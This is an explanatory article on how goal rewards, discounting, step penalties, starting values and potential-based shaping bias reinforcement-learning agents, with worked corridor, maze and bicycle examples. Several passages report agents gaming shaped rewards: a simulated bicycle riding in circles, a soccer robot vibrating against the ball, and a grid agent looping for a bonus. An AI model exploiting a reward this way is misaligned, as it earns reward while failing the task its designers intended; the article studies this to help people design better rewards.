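# How goal rewards in reinforcement learning bias learned policies toward states near the goal

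## Goals, rewards and credit: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers have used it to play Go and video games, to steer stratospheric balloons and, more recently, to train large language models. The designer supplies the reward, a number the program receives after each move, instead of specifying the correct moves. Many tasks have an obvious goal, such as the exit of a maze, and the obvious choice is to reward the program when it gets there. That reward, and the extra rewards designers often add to it, can bias what the program learns toward situations near the goal.

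The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it acts on. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes how the two interact. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy specifies which action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. An episode is one complete attempt, such as one trip through the maze, and ends when the agent enters a terminal state.

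A goal reward (or sparse reward) gives the agent a distinct reward for reaching the goal, and either nothing or a fixed constant at every other step. A dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps, for instance based on the distance from the goal. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, advise using the reward to convey "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". Their example is chess, where an agent rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose. A goal reward avoids this problem, but until the agent first reaches the goal, it has no feedback to learn from and may wander aimlessly for a long time, which Marvin Minsky (1961) called the "plateau problem".

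The quantity that the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of an episode's rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. If R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the rewards of the coming steps, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the very next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the agent becomes more farsighted. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. Often, though, the designer cares about the plain total, such as the score in a game. In those cases, as van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the discount factor is only a setting that makes the learning easier, and the designer can tune it like any other.

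A value function gives the return an agent can expect under a given policy. V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward. An agent that knows the exact Q-values of the best policy can act optimally without planning ahead by picking the action with the highest Q in each state, because those values already include expected future rewards.

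### A corridor with one reward

Suppose an agent is in a long corridor with the goal at one end. It can step toward the goal or away from it. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Let d be the number of steps to the goal.

From d = 1 a single step earns the full 1. From d = 2 the same reward arrives one step later and is worth 0.9. In general the best achievable value is V(d) = γ^(d−1). Now suppose the agent steps the wrong way first. It lands at distance d + 1, where the best value is γ^d, and it has spent one step getting there, so the wrong step is worth γ^(d+1). The difference between the best action and a worse one is the action gap, and here it comes to

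γ^(d−1) − γ^(d+1) = γ^(d−1)(1 − γ²).

The table gives some values, with one more column that the next paragraphs explain.

| Steps to goal | Value of best action | Action gap | Right choice with noisy estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.19 | almost always |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.074 | almost always |
| 30 | 0.047 | 0.009 | about 74% |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.001 | about 53% |

Without discounting (γ = 1), the gap would be zero everywhere, since a late arrival would earn the same return as an early one. In this corridor, discounting creates the only incentive to reach the goal quickly, but it also weakens that incentive with each step away from the goal.

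A shrinking gap causes mistakes only when the learner's values are estimates. In an exactly solved corridor, the step toward the goal has the higher value at every distance, so the agent chooses correctly whether the gap is 0.19 or 0.001. If each value instead carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the error is far too small to matter ten steps from the goal. Fifty steps away, it is about ten times the gap, and the agent picks the right direction only slightly more than half the time. Limited data has the same effect, because an average over few episodes is a noisy estimate.

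Large problems have too many states for a table with one entry each, so the learner fits a function, such as a neural network, in which similar states share parameters. Van Seijen and colleagues studied this on a chain of 50 states with an exit at each end, where always going left is the best policy at any discount factor γ. They updated all states and actions equally, so exploration played no part. A learner with an exact table did well at every discount factor. When neighbouring states shared features, final performance collapsed when γ was below a threshold, and wider sharing raised that threshold. This happened even though the features could represent the correct values exactly.

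Van Seijen and colleagues proposed that the harm comes from gaps of very different sizes in different states, rather than from small gaps. In their tests, multiplying all rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times larger, made little difference. Raising all the values by 100, which makes the gaps smaller relative to the values, also made little difference. In the corridor above, the gap at distance 1 is about 175 times the gap at distance 50; with γ = 0.99 it would be only 1.6 times as large. A learner that minimises its average squared error may make errors of similar size everywhere, and an error that is harmless beside the goal can then exceed the gap far from it. When the agent learned the logarithms of the values, which evens out the gaps, it solved the chain at low discount factors as well. This result is good support for the hypothesis, but the researchers regard their account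 of why uneven gaps hurt as a possible explanation that needs more experiments.

### How the reward travels backwards

The agent in the corridor must learn these values from a reward that arrives only at the end. It has to work out which earlier actions helped produce that reward, a problem called credit assignment.

Q-learning, one of the best-known methods, updates its estimate after every step. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the update is

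Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′ and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The method corrects one estimate by means of the next, which is known as bootstrapping. Let all estimates start at 0 and let the agent walk straight to the goal. In the first successful episode every update replaces 0 with 0 until the last, which raises the value of stepping into the goal from d = 1. In the second success the state at d = 2 has a neighbour with a positive value, and its own estimate rises. The reward thus moves back one state per successful episode, and needs fifty successes to touch the state at d = 50. (An agent that doubles back within an episode can gain a little more.)

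The first non-zero value estimate for a state d steps from the goal is only α^d times the true value, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, the estimate for a state ten steps away starts at one ten-billionth of the true value. That is enough to break a tie in an exact table, but too small to matter for a learner with any noise.

Sutton and Barto show the same slowness in a maze of 47 states with a reward of 1 at the goal. The first episode took about 1,700 steps of near-random wandering. Halfway through the second, a one-step Q-learner had learned the right action in only one state, the one next to the goal, and it took about 25 episodes to come close to the best route. An agent that also replayed 50 remembered transitions after each real step needed about three episodes. The experience from the early episodes was therefore enough to solve the maze, but the one-step learner used very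 little of it.

Monte Carlo methods update without bootstrapping. They wait until the episode ends, then move the estimate for every visited state toward the return that followed it. After one straight walk down the corridor, the estimates for all fifty states have moved in the right direction. The drawback is variance, since the return from an early state depends on every chance event and detour in the rest of the episode. An agent that steps away from the goal three times but still reaches it will credit those three steps too.

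Eligibility traces lie between one-step learning and Monte Carlo learning. The learner keeps a trace for each state, a number that records how recently the agent was there. At every step it multiplies all traces by γλ, where λ is a decay parameter between 0 and 1, and adds 1 to the trace of the current state. It then computes the temporal-difference error, r + γV(next state) − V(current state), and changes the value of every state by α times this error times the state's trace. On the first successful walk, the only non-zero error occurs at the goal, where it equals 1. By then, a state at distance d has a trace of (γλ)^(d−1). With λ = 0, only the last state before the goal is updated, as in one-step learning, and with λ = 1 the updates match those from the Monte Carlo return. With λ = 0.9, the state at distance 10 receives 0.15 of the full update and the state at distance 50 about 0.00003.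 For λ between 0 and 1, a single success updates the whole corridor, but the updates shrink with distance faster than they would from discounting alone.

The fading of credit helps keep temporal-difference methods stable, so removing it calls for caution. The rule that recent actions get more of the credit is called the recency heuristic. In *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, Daley, Machado and White (2024) prove that return estimates converge to the correct values if they obey this rule in a weak sense, meaning that the weight on later errors never increases. They also built the simplest violation they could, a learner that ignores the immediate error and updates each state from the error one step later. In a process with two states and no rewards, where both true values are zero, its estimates moved ever further from the truth whenever the two starting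 values differed.

However, discounting is only a guess about which actions caused a reward. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate credit with a small task in which the first action alone decides whether the agent will be rewarded, so later actions are irrelevant however close they are to the reward. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) describes discounting as a "temporal prior" because nearby actions receive the stronger signal whatever they contributed. With enough episodes the agent can average out the false associations, so it needs more data when the delay is longer. The same paper reports an experiment in Crafter, a survival game in which tools depend on resources gathered much earlier, with the rewards for technological progress moved to the end of the episode. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, then stayed close to random play at every episode limit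 tested, from 150 to 1,000 steps. Since PPO failed even at the shortest limit, the experiment provides little evidence about how the difficulty grows with delay, but it does show a standard method failing on a single late reward.

The question has become pressing because language models now learn under similar conditions. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reports that a model may write more than 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a hard mathematics problem, and that models acting over many turns can use several hundred thousand, before receiving a single reward based on whether the result was right. A common training method, GRPO, gives every token the same credit. This removes the preference for recent steps, but it also means that the step that solved the problem gets no more credit than the others.

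### When the nearer reward wins

Discounting can also favor a nearby goal even when the agent has learned without error. Suppose the agent stands between two exits, one 5 steps away with a reward of 1 and the other 20 steps away with a reward of 2, and that taking either ends the episode. At γ = 0.9, the near exit is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the far one is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.27, so the best policy takes the smaller reward. The far exit would need a reward of nearly 4.9 to match the near one. If the designer wanted the agent to take the larger reward, more training will not help, because the agent already maximizes the discounted return. Raising γ above about 0.955 makes the far exit the better choice.

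A strong preference for near rewards can also improve an agent's performance on the designer's own measure. Van Seijen and colleagues measured agents by their undiscounted total reward over 12 steps. In one task, an agent had to accept a small loss to reach a larger gain later, and high discount factors did better. In another, agents with high discount factors went to a large reward first and had no time left for a small, closer one. Agents with low discount factors took the small reward first and collected both. They conclude that the best discount factor depends on the task and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

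### Three meanings of a bias toward the goal

When people say that a reward biases an agent toward states near the goal, they may mean any of three quite different faults.

An added reward can give the agent a reason to linger near the goal without finishing, which a pure goal reward does not. Suppose the corridor agent receives an extra 0.3 for every step that brings it closer and nothing for stepping back. From d = 1, finishing yields 1.3. Stepping back and forth between d = 1 and d = 2 forever yields 0.3 on every second step, which has a discounted value of about 1.42. The best policy under this reward therefore never enters the goal. Potential-based shaping subtracts reward when the agent moves away as well as adding it when the agent moves closer, so the agent can't gain from such loops.

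The agent may instead move to states that only look close to the goal. Suppose the corridor is folded into a hairpin, so that a cell thirty steps from the goal lies just across a wall from it, and an added reward rises as the straight-line distance to the goal falls. The cell behind the wall then gives almost as much reward as the cells beside the goal. To finish, the agent must first walk away through cells that give less. If the reward for finishing is large enough, that walk is still worthwhile, but an agent that has explored only its own side of the wall has no evidence of this and stays where it is.

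Finally, the agent may act well near the goal and badly far from it. This fault, described in the last column of the table, can occur without any added reward. The reward ranks the actions correctly at every distance, but far from the goal the agent's estimates are too coarse to recover that ranking. This problem is common when agents learn to reach distant goals from recorded data. Better estimates fix it, but they do not fix the back-and-forth stepping at d = 1, which would continue even with perfect estimates.

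## A mouse in a maze: goal reward, step cost and starting values

The corridor agent received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and its estimates all started at 0. With other rewards or starting estimates, the same agent may search a maze thoroughly, walk in circles or avoid the goal. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2006), in *Reward Function and Initial Values*, worked out which values lead to which behaviour. They tested their analysis on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze of 20 × 20 cells.

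The mouse starts at cell (2, 2) and the cheese is at (14, 14). The mouse can move in four directions, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Each move succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise puts the mouse in a random cell next to the intended one. Reaching the cheese ends the trial. The mouse learns by Q-learning with a step size α of 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, and it takes a random action one time in ten.

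### When the goal repels the agent

Let g be the reward for entering the goal and r the reward for every other step. An agent that never reaches the goal collects r + γr + γ²r + …, which adds up to r/(1−γ). Call this amount W, the value of wandering forever. An agent beside the goal that steps into it receives g and then nothing, because the episode is over. Entering is therefore the better choice only if

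g > r/(1−γ).

The same comparison decides what happens farther away. An agent that walks straight to the goal from d steps away collects r on the first d − 1 steps and g on the last, for a total of

V(d) = W + γ^(d−1)(g − W).

If g is larger than W, this value rises with every step toward the goal, and the shortest path is the best policy. The best policy is to avoid the goal forever if g is smaller than W. Matignon and colleagues describe the resulting policy as random everywhere except for a local repulsion around the goal, since all moves that avoid the goal earn the same W.

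With a step reward of 0, any positive goal reward is enough to make finishing better than wandering. But suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.1 for every step it stays upright, with γ = 0.99. Wandering is then worth W = 10, so the robot does better by not finishing if the goal reward is below 10. At γ = 0.9, the threshold would be only 1. Raising the discount factor helped the agent between two exits choose the larger reward, but here it makes finishing less attractive. A negative step reward makes finishing more attractive. At −1 per step and γ = 0.9, W is −10, so the agent would seek out even a goal with a reward of −5.

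Adding the same constant to every reward can thus make avoiding the goal better than reaching it. If the goal reward is 1, the step reward is 0 and γ = 0.9, adding 0.2 to both raises the goal reward to 1.2 and the return from wandering forever to 2. In a task that never ends, the shift would be harmless because it would add the same amount to every policy's return. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that an earlier analysis of constant shifts missed this difference.

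The step reward can also accidentally have the wrong sign in imitation learning, where a program infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) distinguishes the "survival bias" caused by positive rewards from the "termination bias" caused by negative ones, and traces both to the implicit reward of zero for the terminal state. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for such methods, includes a simple test for the problem. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so a method that always prolongs episodes, or always cuts them short, does badly on one version.

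### What the starting values do

The threshold determines which policy the agent ends up with. How it behaves before it has found the goal depends on the starting values. Let every Q-value start at the same number Qᵢ. After a first step that does not reach the goal, the Q-learning update becomes

Q ← Qᵢ + α(1−γ)(W − Qᵢ),

so the estimate moves a small way from Qᵢ toward W. In the mouse's maze, with a goal reward of 1 and a step reward of 0, W is 0 and the estimate covers 1% of the distance.

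If the values start above W, say at 0.1, the value of the action the mouse has just tried drops to 0.099. The untried actions in that cell are still at 0.1, so the mouse keeps choosing actions it has not yet tried. Matignon and colleagues call this systematic exploration. If the values start at exactly 0, they do not change, and the mouse wanders at random until it first finds the cheese. If they start below W, say at −0.1, the value of the tried action rises to −0.099, the highest in its cell. The mouse then repeats that action and ends up "moving round in circles".

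Over 50 runs, mice with high starting values covered more of the maze and found the cheese sooner in the early trials than mice that started at 0. In later trials they took more steps because they kept exploring, and higher starting values led to more extra steps. The cheese is at least 24 moves from the start, so the true value of the starting cell is at most 0.9²³, or about 0.09. A starting value of 0.1 is therefore too high for every cell that far away, and the mouse keeps exploring because it takes many visits to lower the estimate.

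*Choix de la fonction de renforcement et des valeurs initiales*, a French companion paper by the same researchers, explains that there is no curve for mice with negative starting values because their episodes never ended. The values in the region where the mouse circled approached 0, but a computer can represent numbers extremely close to 0 (down to about 10⁻³⁰⁸), so the differences between them persisted. With a W other than 0, rounding would have made the values equal much sooner, and the mouse would gradually have explored its surroundings.

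Starting values can prevent fast learning even when an extra reward separates the optimal moves from all others. Müller and Kudenko gave a learner in a 25 × 25 grid an extra reward calculated from the true values, so that every optimal move earned 0 and every other move earned less. The learner improved quickly when its estimates started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. A learner that starts at 1 has to try every action, possibly many times, before the good ones stand out, while one that starts at −1 can settle on whichever poor action it tries first.

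### Paying for arrival or charging for each step

A designer can get systematic exploration without changing the starting values. A reward of −1 for each step lowers W to −10 at γ = 0.9, so estimates that start at the usual 0 are above it. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, compared this "action penalty" with a goal reward by how many actions a Q-learner with no prior knowledge needs to reach the goal for the first time.

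Under the goal reward, with all values starting at 0, the agent has no record of what it has tried until it finds the goal. Until then it walks randomly, and the average number of actions it needs to reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states. For example, in a row of 21 cells where one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, the agent must choose correctly 20 times in succession, which takes about two million actions on average.

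Under the action penalty, the worst case grows only as n³, because the values change from the first action. Each action the agent tries loses value relative to the untried ones, so the table of values becomes a rough record of where the agent has been.

High starting values achieve the same thing without a penalty. In his doctoral thesis, *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (1997), Koenig proves that a goal reward with all values starting at 1 has the same n³ bound. In this design, an action's value falls from 1 to γ the first time the agent tries it. In a penalty design whose undiscounted values start at −1, it falls from −1 to −2. Taking logarithms converts one table of values into the other, so the two agents make identical choices if they break ties in the same way. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*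 (1996), Koenig and Simmons recommend either a penalty or high starting values to make such tasks tractable without altering the algorithm.

Koenig and Simmons show in *Exploration with and without a Map* that no method that starts without a map can improve on the order of n³ actions in the worst case. But they also describe a family of state spaces where a learner that builds a map as it goes needs at most on the order of n² actions, while Q-learning can need on the order of n³.

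The exponential figure is also a worst case, and an ordinary maze takes far fewer steps. When the agent can undo every move, a random walk does not keep losing all its progress, and in a plain corridor it reaches the far end after roughly n² steps. For this reason, Koenig regards grid worlds as easy and warns against relying on them alone to compare methods. The proofs for Q-learning assume deterministic actions, and Koenig left random outcomes to later work. The mouse experiments suggest that starting values have a similar effect when moves are unreliable.

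Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, repeated the comparison on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95 and found that Q-learning was faster with the step penalty than with the goal reward. The smallest action gap was 0.0024 with the goal reward, 0.0485 with the penalty and 0.0509 with both. These figures follow from the formula for V(d), which makes every action gap proportional to g − W. That factor is 1 for the goal reward, 20 for the penalty and 21 for both. The penalty therefore enlarges all gaps by the same factor. Such scaling made little difference in van Seijen and colleagues' tests without exploration, so better exploration is the likelier reason for the faster learning.

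The evidence from neural networks is less uniform. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) trained a network to drive an underpowered car out of a valley that they had extended to make the goal hard to find. When the car received 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, returning it to its starting point at random times sped up learning because it found the goal more often. When the car received −1 per step, the resets did not help, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that finding the goal was no longer the main obstacle.

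A step penalty gives no such help if the untrained agent almost never reaches the goal. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, found that success on simulated robot tasks depended on how often the initial, random behaviour hit the target. They considered ten hits in 20,000 steps enough. They also compared three rewards for moving a robot arm to a target: −1 per step until arrival, a reward based on distance, and 1 for every step spent on the target. Agents learned most slowly with the step penalty, but their final policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easier version of the task and twice as fast on the harder one.

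Neither design is safe in an environment with traps if the agent discounts. Suppose a robot can take a 2-step route with an even chance of falling down a staircase and getting stuck there permanently, or a safe route of 20 steps. With a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the dangerous route is worth 0.45 and the safe one 0.14. A discounted step penalty ranks the routes in the same order, because it changes only W and the factor g − W. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) shows that a step penalty without discounting guarantees a plan that reaches the goal, provided one exists, because a robot stuck forever at the foot of the stairs would accumulate an unlimited penalty.

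### A distance reward that leads into dead ends

Both designs give the same reward for every cell except the goal. Matignon and colleagues also tried a dense reward of −d², where d is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the mouse and the cheese, ignoring walls. The penalty shrinks as the mouse gets closer. All values started at 0.

After a few trials, the mouse began to get stuck in dead ends near the cheese, which the researchers call "unlearning". At first, the starting value of 0 was far above the true values, which were negative, so the mouse preferred untried actions and explored its way out. Once it had learned more accurate values, turning back meant choosing a lower-valued action, so it escaped only when it happened to take several exploratory actions in a row, which was rare.

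In a maze with walls, the shortest path is not necessarily the best overall policy under this reward, although Matignon and colleagues state that it is. Suppose a dead end lies at distance 3 from the cheese, and the way out leads through cells at distances 4, 5 and 6 before the distance falls again. A mouse that stays put by pushing against a wall receives −9 per step, for a discounted return of −90 at γ = 0.9. Walking out and on to the cheese gives about −104, ignoring the unreliable moves. Staying is the better policy, and more exploration would not change that. Measuring distance along the open paths would prevent this problem.

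### A bell around the goal

As a safer alternative, Matignon and colleagues proposed a reward that is almost flat far from the goal and rises only in its neighbourhood:

r = β · exp(−d²/2σ²).

The height β was 10, and the width σ determined how far the slope extended. All values started at 100, which is β/(1−γ), to prevent circling. With σ = 3.5, the slope reached about 10 steps from the cheese, and the mouse started to unlearn after about 80 trials. With σ = 2, the slope reached only about 6 steps, and the mouse learned faster and did not unlearn.

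The success at σ = 2 is surprising, because this reward appears to fail the researchers' own test. The best policy would be to wait beside the cheese and never take it. One step from the cheese, the reward is 10 · e^(−1/8), or about 8.8, so a mouse that stays there forever gets a discounted return of 8.8/(1 − 0.9), or about 88. Entering the cheese cell gives only 10 and ends the trial. Even if the mouse has no wall to push against and so can't stay in place, stepping back and forth between distances 1 and 2 returns about 74.

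This conclusion assumes that the goal has no onward value. The mouse never acts from the cheese cell, so that cell's Q-values stay at their starting value of 100. If the program uses them in the update, entering is worth 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100, more than the 88 for waiting. Matignon and colleagues do not specify which convention they used, but only using the starting value fits their result. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes an onward value of zero as standard practice. Under that convention, the bell-shaped reward would train the mouse to wait rather than enter the cheese cell.

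The second convention also helps explain why the width matters. The table applies it to the dead end described above, again with reliable moves and γ = 0.9.

| Reward | Staying in the dead end | Walking out to the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| −d² | −90 | −104 |
| Bell, σ = 3.5 | 69 | 73 |
| Bell, σ = 2 | 32 | 55 |
| 1 at the cheese, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0.43 |

At σ = 3.5, leaving is only slightly better than staying, and a somewhat deeper dead end would make staying better. At σ = 2, the dead end gives so little reward that leaving is clearly better. A designer who doesn't know where the walls are can't tell in advance which width is safe.

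### A bias that fades

Matignon and colleagues therefore preferred to leave the reward alone and put the hint into the starting values. The reward is again 1 at the cheese and 0 elsewhere, and each value starts at

Qᵢ = β · exp(−d²/2σ²) + δ + W,

where δ sets how much the agent explores far from the goal. In the maze they used β = 0.001, σ = 13 and δ = 0. Cells nearer the cheese thus start with slightly higher values, but the differences are tiny compared with the reward of 1. By the tenth trial, the mouse needed only a sixth as many steps to reach the cheese as a mouse whose values started at 0.

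Like the distance reward, the hint ignores walls, but it caused no trouble with dead ends. When the mouse bumps into the end wall, the update lowers the value of that action by 1%, which makes the other actions in the cell more attractive. No new reward restores the lost value, whereas the distance reward repeats its misleading signal at every step.

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Speed for Robot Control*, another paper on the same experiments, the three researchers extend their warning about distance rewards to potential-based shaping. Their maze results do not support this. The reward −d² depends on the mouse's position, whereas potential-based shaping rewards the change in potential from one state to the next. Wiewiora also proved in 2003 that such shaping is equivalent to biasing the starting values, which is the method the researchers recommend.

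They also tested these choices on a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly. The controller has to swing it back and forth to build up momentum, then slow it in time to keep it upright. Each trial lasted 20 seconds, and the researchers counted the trials before the first success. (A trial succeeded if the pendulum stayed within 45 degrees of upright for longer than the average of the last 1,000 trials.)

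The pendulum task was very hard to learn with a reward of 1 near upright, 0 elsewhere and starting values of 0. Raising the starting values to 0.1 helped considerably, and adding a bias toward the upright position brought no obvious further gain. Rewarding the height of the pendulum's tip, a common choice for this task, gave disappointing results with starting values of 0. That reward is positive above the horizontal, so states the controller had already visited there had higher values than new ones, and it circled among them. A narrow bell-shaped reward with starting values of 10 did about as well as the simple reward with starting values of 0.1. Combining the bell-shaped reward with a bias in the starting values was fastest, with a first success in under 1,000 trials.

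In every case the pendulum eventually stayed up for about 14 of the 20 seconds, so the choices affected the controller's learning speed much more than its final performance. The bell-shaped reward also suited the pendulum better than the maze, because a pendulum trial does not end at the goal. The task is to stay near upright for as long as possible, so a reward that encourages lingering does no harm.

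## A simulated bicycle that rode in circles, and the theorem that explains it

Unlike the mouse's hint, which faded as the mouse learned, an extra reward stays available throughout training. If going around a loop once gives the agent a net gain in reward, the agent can repeat the loop for the same gain each time. The best-known example is a simulated bicycle.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to both balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to the task's own reward to guide learning. The name comes from psychology, where B. F. Skinner found that he had to reward any movement toward a lever to train a rat to push it.

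In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to their description, which Klassen quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). On each lap, half the ride brings the bicycle closer to the goal and the other half takes it away. If the bonus is proportional to the distance gained, the agent earns 40 metres' worth of reward per lap on a circle with a radius of 20 metres, without making any lasting progress.

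Later accounts often change the story. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) places the circles near the goal, while Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), attribute them to a bonus for balancing. The location matters because the original bicycle did not linger near the goal. Its bonus depended on its direction of travel, not its position, so a circle earned about as much far from the goal as close to it.

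A soccer-playing robot had a similar fault. Its designers added a reward for touching the ball, and the robot learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate, touching it repeatedly. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* credits the case to the 1999 paper that contains the theorem below. In Parr's version, the accumulated reward for touching the ball outweighed the reward for scoring, and the robot never tried to score. Neither account gives the sizes of the two rewards.

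### Three bonuses on the same loop

States A and B are neighbours, and B is one step closer to the goal. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and the task gives no reward in either state. The table compares three ways to reward one unit of progress. The last three columns give the total discounted bonus for an agent that starts at A and continues forever.

| Bonus | A to B | B to A | Back and forth | Move to B and stay | Stay at A |
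|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 1 | 0 | 50.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Signed progress | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Potential-based | 0.99 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bicycle earned a bonus for moving toward the goal but no penalty for moving away. If each step toward the goal earns 1, an agent that alternates between stepping toward the goal and stepping away earns 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The goal reward would have to be nearly that large before the agent preferred to finish.

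Penalizing backward steps removes almost all of this gain. The total is now 1 − γ + γ² − …, or 1/(1 + γ), which is about 0.5. It stays positive because each penalty comes after the reward it offsets and is therefore discounted more. An agent that makes one unit of progress and loses it k steps later keeps a net reward of 1 − γᵏ. This is only 0.01 for k = 1 but 0.39 for k = 50, so an agent that has to back out of a dead end still has a small incentive to delay.

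Potential-based shaping corrects for this delay. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives a bonus of

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

In the table, Φ is 0 at A and 1 at B. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 0.99. Moving back gives −1, which is −0.99 after one step of discounting, so the two rewards cancel. Staying at B gives −0.01 per step, and over an endless stay these discounted penalties add up to −0.99, which also cancels the reward for moving there. If the potentials were 10 and 11 instead, all three totals would be −10. The total depends on the agent's starting state but not on its actions.

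In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the bicycle's problem in a 20 × 20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner and received a reward at the goal in the bottom right. As a hint, it also received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down and nothing for moves left or up, with γ = 0.99, as in the top row of the table. Over 100 episodes, its performance got worse as it learned to loop for the bonus instead of heading to the goal. An agent without the bonus did not have this problem and performed better.

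### Why the potentials cancel

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding a bonus of the form γΦ(next) − Φ(current) to the reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, whatever the potential function Φ.

The proof needs only the sum of the bonuses along a path. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, and let G be the return from the task's own rewards. Over the first three steps, the discounted bonuses are

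[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second step subtracts it. The second step adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Every potential between the two ends of the path cancels in this way, which mathematicians call a telescoping sum. The return with shaping is therefore

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, γⁿ shrinks to 0 and takes the middle term with it, provided the discount factor is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task does end, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to 0. In both cases

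G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it has not yet acted. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from every policy's return from a given starting state, so the policies' ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that this holds for all policies, not just the best one. A policy that falls slightly short of the optimum therefore falls short by the same amount after shaping.

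Shaping also shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action gaps don't change. In the corridor from the first section, a wrong step fifty moves from the goal lowers the return by 0.001 with or without shaping. Shaping can still help the agent learn sooner which step is wrong.

The theorem also shows how to repair the distance reward that kept the mouse in dead ends. Suppose the designer uses −d² as a potential instead of as the reward, and gives a reward of 1 at the cheese. In the dead end at distance 3, with γ = 0.9, pushing against the wall now earns (0.9 − 1) × (−9), or 0.9, per step. If the mouse stays forever, the discounted total is 9. The discounted bonuses on the way out to the cheese also total 9, and the cheese adds 0.43, its discounted value from the dead end. Leaving is therefore better by exactly the value of the cheese, however misleading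 the distances are.

### The other half of the theorem

Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary. Any other bonus may lead to a suboptimal policy "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, formally describes a task by its states, actions, chances of moving from one state to another, and rewards.

Parr explains the condition in terms of loops. If there is no discounting and the bonus adds up to zero around every loop, we can pick any state as a reference point and define the potential Φ(s) as the total bonus along a path from there to s. All such paths have the same total, because each forms a loop when combined with the same path back. The bonus for a single step is then the potential at its end minus the potential at its start.

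A bonus that is not a difference of potentials therefore adds up to something other than zero around some loop. If the total is positive, then in some task the agent's best policy is to go round that loop forever. If the total is negative, then some task rewards each trip round the loop by slightly less than the bonus subtracts, so the bonus makes the agent give up trips that the task itself rewards.

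Any other kind of bonus therefore leads to the wrong policy in some task, but not necessarily in the task at hand. Harutyunyan and colleagues make the same qualification in a footnote, where they say the form is necessary if the designer knows nothing about how the environment moves from state to state. In a corridor where the agent cannot turn back, for example, the bicycle's one-sided bonus would do no harm, because the agent could not circle back to collect it again.

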